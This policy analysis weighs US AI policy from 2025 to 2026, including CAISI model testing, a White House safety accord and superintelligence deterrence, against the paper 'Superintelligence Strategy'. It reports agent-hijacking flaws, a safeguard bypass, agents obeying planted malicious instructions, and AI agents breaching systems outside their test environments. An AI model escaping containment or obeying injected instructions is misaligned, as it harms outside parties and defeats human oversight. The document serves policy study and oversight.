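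Liability gives companies less incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. American reactor operators address this with a shared insurance pool of roughly $16 billion, but the paper does not propose one for AI misuse. It also does not specify what would happen if a developer released a model that had failed its test. Washington has not adopted the presumption.

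### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Action Plan relies on to evaluate advanced models, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to the accounting firm EY.

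In 2025, through this cooperation, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who exploited them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI and its British counterpart also found a way around Anthropic's safeguards that worked for many kinds of forbidden requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of its system in response.

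CAISI does not need permission to test open-weight models. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it found that agents running on the company's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. CAISI published that result itself, but much of what the public knows about its tests of American models comes from the developers.

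CAISI has also worked on chemical risks. In October 2026, Scale AI, Wang's former company, published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks a model poses (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership*, 2026).

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to the AI models best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. According to EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

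Officials finalized the hacking tests by August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure or report the results. The White House then did not make the framework public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

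The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers could train their models to pass published test questions. But it could still name the companies that took part. A voluntary program depends partly on companies being embarrassed to refuse, and they won't be if the public can't tell who refused.

The plan's other recommendations on AI safety also leave the decisions to developers. The plan supports research on interpretability and control, which could help prevent the loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but does not require companies to use the results. It also has agencies help developers guard against hackers and insider threats, but does not include the paper's mandatory penetration tests.

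### Gene-synthesis screening

A terrorist with a good recipe for a virus would still have to make it. Many companies that synthesize custom DNA for laboratories compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions this practice as a model for AI safeguards but does not propose extending it.

The Action Plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to screen, because universities are major customers. The requirement would not cover buyers without federal funding, so a terrorist group could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

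The administration was slow to put this into practice. A Biden-era framework would have applied a similar condition to federal grants from April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Under the new version, violators were to lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The office missed its August deadline and had not issued a replacement by the start of 2026. It is unclear whether one came into force later that year.

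Screening software also has to be updated as AI improves. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

### The White House accord

By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. The same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

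Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
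3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the system and hears from both the internal teams and the auditor.

Public companies use a similar structure to prevent accounting fraud. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. The board committee could matter a good deal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors could have heard those warnings directly, while a team that answered only to the executives might have changed nothing.

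The accord contained no dates. The task force began work in October on a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, recounts. On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
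- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before their deadline for having standards to audit against. The accord asks them to work toward common standards, but unless they agree on some, each auditor may be checking a company against rules that company wrote. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

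### If a company breaks the accord

The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Other laws could still apply to some violations. If a company told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue it for deception. California has already sued OpenAI partly over its statements about safety. But a company that openly left the accord would not have deceived anyone. The government could still stop buying from that company, as it stopped buying from Anthropic in February 2026 over military uses of AI, but no president is required to do so.

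The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A Republican objection soon blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

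### Restraint by individual companies

Anthropic has sometimes gone further than Washington asked. In May 2025 it tightened security and misuse filters for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. The new security standard was meant to stop criminals and terrorists, much as Superintelligence Strategy recommends, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders.

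On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company is continuing smaller-scale research but has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

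Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers are still working and its competitors can keep training. The pause gives the company time to improve its safeguards but does little to slow the industry.

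The pause on releases does more against terrorism, because the public can't misuse the model without access to it. But Anthropic will decide for itself when its filters are good enough. Commercial pressure could shorten the pause, particularly if a competitor releases a similar model first.

### Audits compared with mandatory tests

| | Mandatory tests in the paper | CAISI's agreements | Audits under the accord |
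|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The government | The government | An auditor the company hires |
| Can a developer refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to classified weapons knowledge | Yes | Possible | No provision |
| Main subject | Safeguards against weapons misuse | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | Whether the company's controls work |
| Power to stop a release | None specified | None | None |

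The audits could catch some problems that the paper's mandatory tests would miss, because those tests cover people misusing a model, not accidents during development such as the Hugging Face break-in. For such accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend isolating and monitoring AI systems, measures that the accord's internal controls could include.

The audits are a poor substitute for government tests of weapons misuse. An auditor without a security clearance can confirm that a filter is switched on, but may not know whether an answer that got past it would help someone make a nerve agent. CAISI can draw on agencies that have this knowledge. Its tests are much closer to what the paper proposes, except that developers can decline them.

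That exception matters because a terrorist needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. If six companies test their models thoroughly and a seventh refuses, a terrorist would choose the seventh company's model. Congress could address this by requiring every developer of advanced models to take part in CAISI's tests, which would add little work for the companies that already do.

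## Deterring rival superintelligence projects

Deterrence is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the Trump administration has adopted very little of it. The Action Plan tells agencies to gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, and Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. But the administration has not said publicly which foreign projects it would consider intolerable or what it would do about them.

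### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM, a standoff based on the threat of sabotage, with nuclear deterrence, which the superpowers had to maintain deliberately. In 1972, for example, Washington and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses so that neither side could expect to strike first and survive retaliation.

The most important step is for rivals to agree on what each hostile act would mean. The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, with these rungs:

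1. spying on a project;
2. covert sabotage;
3. open cyberattacks;
4. physical attacks on data centers or their power plants;
5. broader hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If a large American data center lost power during a crisis, officials would have to decide whether it was an accident, a warning about one project or the start of a war. They would be less likely to guess wrong if both governments had already explained which projects they would act against and how far they would go.

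Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They suggest formal understandings against making the sites invulnerable. They estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, or six to ten years if an ordinary one takes two. Rivals could sabotage the construction during that time.

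The remaining measures help states find out what a project is doing and stop it if necessary:

| | One state acts alone | Rivals act together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a project is doing | Espionage | Inspections |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Inspections would protect ordinary AI services, because a government that cannot tell a chatbot's data center from a superintelligence project might attack both. Companies and their governments therefore have a reason to let inspectors in.

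### Intelligence on foreign projects

The Action Plan comes closest to this deterrence scheme on espionage. In the AGORA copy, it directs the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to prioritize working together on intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects and to share what they learn.

The recommendation appears in a list about AI adoption, just after a recommendation to compare how much American and rival security agencies use AI, so its main purpose seems to be keeping up with competitors. The intelligence it calls for could also support deterrence, but the plan does not specify what officials should do if they discover a dangerous project.

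Such a project would be hard to recognize. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Take the paper's example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If each copy needed a server with eight chips, and each chip used 2 kilowatts, the project would draw:

10,000 × 8 × 2 kilowatts = 160 megawatts.

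A satellite could find a site that large, but many commercial data centers are just as big. One server can also run several copies of the AI at once, so the real project might be much smaller. American spies would need to learn what the chips were computing, which would probably require a source inside the project or access to its network.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually carry out inspections. An AI inspector would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was building a prohibited model. It would reveal less than a human inspector, who might remember or leak what they saw. Superintelligence Strategy calls the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust software that one of them could have tampered with.

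Washington has no AI inspection agreement with Beijing, and it has left both treaties that the paper uses as models. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2020, Trump withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for military preparations.

### Data centers that can resist a superpower

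The Action Plan and the paper mostly discuss different facilities when they address data center security, so they may not contradict each other as directly as they appear to. In the AGORA copy, the Action Plan recommends that data centers for the military and intelligence agencies be able to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The paper calls security against a superpower implausible and describes hardening massive data centers as unwise.

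The paper objects to superpower-proof security mainly because AI companies would need years of intense effort to achieve it and would lose many of their foreign researchers. A classified data center avoids most of these problems because it runs models that a company has already trained, and the government can limit access to people with security clearances. It mainly protects the intelligence reports and military plans that officials give the model. It does less to protect the model itself, because a spy could still steal the company's copy of the weights.

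The objection to hardening data centers is that it could alarm rivals. If Beijing believed that an invulnerable site was meant to secure a monopoly on superintelligence, it might attack before the site was finished. A computer that sorts intercepted messages poses no such threat, and the plan's passage does not propose burying data centers or shielding them from missiles. The new standards could deal mostly with hackers and intruders.

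A conflict could still arise if the secure sites became very large. Chips that run a finished model can often train a new one, and Washington would probably not let Chinese inspectors into a classified building. Beijing would have little reason to worry about a site with a few thousand chips, but it might suspect that one with several hundred thousand was a hidden superintelligence project. The plan does not limit the sites' size or specify whether companies should apply the same standards to their largest training centers, where the paper's objections would be strongest.

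Golden Dome, the national missile defense system that Trump ordered in January 2025, is a bigger challenge to mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and Golden Dome is supposed to stop such missiles. Their list of possible superweapons also includes a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to strike back. If Golden Dome worked, it would protect American data centers from missiles, though hackers and disloyal employees could still damage them. Trump did not order it to protect data centers, but Chinese planners would have to consider that effect.

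Washington has no policy of keeping data centers away from cities either. Some of the Energy Department's sites, such as Idaho National Laboratory, happen to be remote, but the world's largest cluster of data centers is in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, D.C. Many online services run faster near their users, but AI models can be trained almost anywhere. The government could therefore ask companies to move only their most advanced projects, at modest cost.

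### Dominance and the Genesis Mission

The Action Plan opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chinese officials judging an American superintelligence project would have reason to take this statement seriously, even though it does not call for a strategic monopoly.

The National Security Strategy of December 2025 also contains no warning about foreign superintelligence projects. Its goals include having American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing lead the world, and it lists AI among the fields that will decide future military power. It discusses deterrence at length, particularly over Taiwan, where it favors military superiority.

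The Genesis Mission looks more like the crash program that *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

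The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Genesis order instead directs AI at problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. It does not mention superintelligence, and it relies on many laboratories and companies rather than one secret compound.

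Even so, some of the mission's work could contribute to the runaway AI research that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about. The order's priorities include semiconductors, and agents that automate physics research might also be able to improve AI. Several of the participating laboratories design nuclear weapons, so outsiders will see only part of what they do. Washington could reassure Beijing by publishing how much computing power the mission spends on AI research and by letting foreign scientists see its civilian work.

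### No declared threshold

By early December 2026, the administration had not publicly named a level of AI development that it would not tolerate in a rival. It might have a classified policy, or have warned Beijing privately. But a threat cannot deter a government that does not know about it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making each side's readiness to act common knowledge.

Superintelligence Strategy does not set a precise threshold either. It says a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. An appendix names three abilities that should guide policy: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Autonomous research is the most useful of these as a threshold for MAIM because it could lead to a sudden monopoly. Officials would still have to decide how much human involvement was enough to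 keep a project below that threshold.

In the annual defense law that Trump signed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee's tasks include forecasting the path to AGI and assessing how far rivals have come. Its report is due by the end of January 2027 and could propose thresholds, though the law does not specifically require them.

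A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require American developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. The department would also propose ways to prevent or manage the arrival of superintelligence, with nationalization among the options. These powers would matter for deterrence because Washington cannot credibly promise Beijing that American companies will stay below a threshold if it has no authority over them. Congress has not passed the bill.

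In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. They consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, and ranked such a strategy first in importance, although the heading of its section puts it tenth. They found that no government office was responsible for writing one.

Gekker and colleagues want a strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI. It would combine a detailed, mostly classified internal policy with a short public statement that left some doubt about the exact response. Washington might answer the theft of model weights with economic sanctions, for example. They warn that naming AI facilities as strategic assets could draw attention to the facilities' value and weaknesses.

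This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which is meant to restrain the United States as well as its rivals. If Washington could deter all sabotage of its own projects, Beijing would lose its main way of stopping an American bid for monopoly. The two ideas are compatible only if the United States punishes attacks on ordinary AI services but tolerates limited action against a project that both sides had agreed was too dangerous. American officials would find that exception very hard to defend in public.

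The administration has responded to dangerous Chinese AI by trying to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may help American companies find and fix weaknesses first, but it does not set a limit on what China can develop.

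### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" means neither side has a reason to strike first. The presidents use the phrase for the whole relationship, so it commits neither of them to restraint in AI.

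Just before the September summit in Washington, US and Chinese officials held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. At the summit, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue, meet again by November, and open a channel for AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

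The channel could be useful for MAIM. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. China could do the same. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be or what each side would have to report. Beijing would also have to believe Washington's explanation, and it would have more reason to if it could verify it.

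The presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on November 19 without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so it is unclear what they meant. Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation. That position, as he described it, is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how it would work.

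As officials have described them, none of these agreements limits a superintelligence project or lets either country inspect the other's. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A slower path to superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will end as trade and growing wealth ease the rivalry enough for the great powers to develop superintelligence together. AI would still help to improve AI, but several countries would supervise the work and negotiate how to share the benefits. People would have to inspect the work at each stage, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept would slow it greatly.

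The paper's standard for acceptable risk comes from the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. Superintelligence Strategy warns that governments in a race might accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

Trump has rejected slowing AI development. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026, after several AI company leaders had expressed support for a slower pace, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would keep its lead over China. They cite a New York Times report whose headline paraphrased him as saying that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*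 (2026), he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, Washington has time to negotiate before either country has a project that the other feels it must stop. Washington could start by offering to exchange information about the largest training runs, though for now it would rely partly on American companies to volunteer that information.

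## Whether the competitiveness measures are safe without deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the superpowers to compete in chip production and drones rather than for a strategic monopoly. Washington has joined that competition without agreeing with Beijing on any limit to superintelligence projects. This could be dangerous because the chips and data centers that strengthen an economy could also be used to pursue a monopoly. However, some critics doubt that deterrence would make the competition safer.

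### How the measures depend on each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not set out the dependence between its measures as a single argument, but one can assemble it from four claims:

1. A country can use the chips, data centers and researchers that strengthen its economy to develop superintelligence as well.
2. Its rivals cannot reliably tell from outside which use it intends.
3. A government that fears a rival's monopoly will speed up its own project, sabotage the rival's, or both.
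4. An agreed limit, with some way to check it, would ease that fear, and current policy contains no substitute.

If all four claims are true, every large American data center enriches the country but also makes the standoff more dangerous. This argument applies mainly to chip factories, data centers and visas for AI scientists. It doesn't apply to drones, which can't train models, or to legal duties for AI agents, which don't threaten Beijing.

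The claim about dual use is the hardest to dispute. By the earlier estimate, a project running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher might need about 160 megawatts, so Stargate's planned 10 gigawatts could power about 60 such projects. Switching its data centers from commercial work to these projects would take new software but no new buildings. Rendall and colleagues think that using AI coding agents to engineer AI may already be an early stage of AI improving itself, so a company could drift into runaway research without deciding to make a bid, while trying to build a better product.

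Rivals may be able to judge each other's intentions better than the argument assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) pointed to several signs that no race was under way: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models had open weights. These signs could reassure Beijing that Washington has no secret crash program, but they would reveal much less about what a private laboratory was doing with its own chips.

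Fear also might not lead to an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. So the lack of a crisis so far is weak evidence about what would happen once the danger became obvious.

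A monopoly might be harder to achieve than either government fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a one-generation lead in AI may not be enough to dominate a rival, and that a state might need to be many generations ahead. A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop a major state's best spies. These obstacles weaken the case for racing, but they would calm a rival only if its leaders believed a monopoly was that hard to achieve.

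### When holding back pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoff tables to argue that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest. Their first table represents the view they reject, and they revise its numbers as they add each argument. The table shows one country's payoff.

| Argument added | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
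|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and to race otherwise.

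Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to illustrate their reasoning, and only the order of the numbers matters. The increase from 3 to 5 assumes that rivals can cooperate usefully, which many supporters of racing deny. The reduction for catastrophes has better support because it does not depend on any one danger. They list five, including preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would directly remove only one of the five, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals.

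Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much two countries would have to fear losing control before a moratorium on superintelligence served both of them. Each country chooses to race or to pause, and there are three possible outcomes:

- A country that develops superintelligence safely gets 1.
- If its rival does so safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything.
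- If the winner loses control, both countries get −C. When C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause makes development completely safe but slower. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model also includes uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes a small lead less decisive.

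Take two evenly matched countries, with W at 1 and the uncertainty at the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues examine. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82%. If C is 3, its expected payoff is:

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) ≈ 0.33.

It would have done better to pause. The same method gives the other payoffs:

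| One country's situation | Payoff if C is 1 | Payoff if C is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When C is 3, a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race, because neither country wants to be the only one that pauses. In this example, a mutual pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races.

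Adding sabotage to the model shows what deterrence could contribute. If C is 1 and sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, a 13% chance of sabotage would reduce the racer's expected payoff from 0.57 to about 0.50, no better than pausing. Deterrence could therefore protect a pause between governments that worry little about losing control. It would not start a pause, because if two countries were already racing, each would still be worse off pausing alone.

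Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified. Its two countries choose once, at the same time, and the contest ends when one succeeds. Real governments can change course and must deal with elections, companies and other countries. The model also does not specify how a country would check that its rival had paused, which matters most when a mutual race is also stable.

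Their claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely is less convincing than the model. They argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control, citing expert warnings, polls and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked. In one poll they cite, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but the model depends on the beliefs of the governments making the choice.

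### If MAIM is already the default

The easiest defense of Washington's policy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* itself. If mutual vulnerability already exists, the White House does not have to make it official policy. China and the United States can threaten each other's data centers regardless of what the Action Plan includes. Nuclear deterrence likewise existed for years before the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. On this view, the Action Plan could omit MAIM and still benefit from it.

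This is a good answer to anyone who thinks deterrence begins with a presidential announcement. But MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, also say the standoff needs the right stabilizing measures, and Washington has adopted few of them.

If MAIM is the default, ignoring it is risky because American companies could approach a threshold that Beijing has never announced. Washington could reduce that risk without endorsing MAIM by asking Beijing what kinds of projects it would consider a threat.

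### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of the Action Plan can argue that a large American lead is the best protection against both China and unsafe AI. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. If the United States were a year ahead, it could pause for six months to study a dangerous model and still finish first, which would be impossible with a lead of only a week.

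The game model partly supports him, because a lead makes Washington more willing to join a mutual pause, but it also makes Beijing less willing. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both countries made the same choice, with the other assumptions unchanged. The leader would then join a pause once C exceeded about 0.4, compared with 1.6 for evenly matched countries. The country that was behind would join only once C exceeded about 2.8, because racing alone would be its best chance of catching up. If C were 2, evenly matched countries could sustain a pause, but these two could not.

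Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that Washington could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules. The plan also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

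Racing also uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior are of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails. A lead is valuable for safety only if someone has the authority to use it to slow development, and Washington has no general power to make a company pause.

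The argument for staying ahead is much stronger if China will race regardless. Roussel and colleagues report a warning from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a pro-market think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. AEI cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. This shows that a major Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that China's government has a program to dominate the world with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

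Washington has not pursued the largest possible lead either. It approved H200 sales to China, which Rendall and colleagues see as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. The sales weaken the claim that America's lead will keep the country safe.

### Judging the plan as a competitiveness policy

Another defense is that the Action Plan was never meant to deal with superintelligence. A plan for permits, exports and job training does not have to contain a doctrine on sabotage, which officials might prefer to keep classified. A public list of Chinese projects that Washington would not tolerate could also look like a threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing supports this defense because it requires a finish line, such as complete dominance over rivals. They note that there is no "GDP race", so a government that only wants more growth and a larger share of the AI market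 is not racing in their sense.

In the AEI article *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, Pethokoukis (2025) says the plan is honestly presented as an attempt at competitiveness policy. He supports its emphasis on infrastructure and its rejection of comprehensive regulation. But he worries that, by not addressing AGI and superintelligence, it leaves the country vulnerable to machines that could outthink their makers and act against their wishes. He cites *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example of what a fuller policy might look like, and wonders what Trump's version would be.

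Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) makes a similar criticism on narrower grounds. It praises the plan's support for research into how AI systems work but says the plan does not address what happens as they become more intelligent than people. It argues that the government should fund that research on a large scale because companies earn less from it than from building more capable systems.

The defense is fair to the plan as a document. A data center permit is not reckless just because it doesn't mention superintelligence. But the administration needed to address superintelligence somewhere, and it has not done so in its public strategy documents. The title "Winning the Race" also makes it harder to claim that the plan is only about growth.

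### If deterrence would not work

Leaving MAIM out of American policy would matter little if MAIM could not work. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence rests on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM lacks such a line. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applies a standard account of deterrence, in which one side must clearly communicate what it will not accept and credibly threaten to punish the other side for doing it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

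Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments can agree on the line in advance. A defender could add that some vagueness is useful, since a country that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. That works for a cautious government, but one that thinks it is losing may take the vagueness as permission to go further.

Hidden projects are a more serious problem. Spies and inspectors can watch the largest data centers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without huge sites. If the computing power needed for a dangerous project halved every year, a project that needed 160 megawatts today would need 20 in three years. Sabotage might delay the most advanced projects without stopping progress elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept much of this because they do not expect the standoff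 to last forever, but it would have to produce an agreement before the projects became too small to find.

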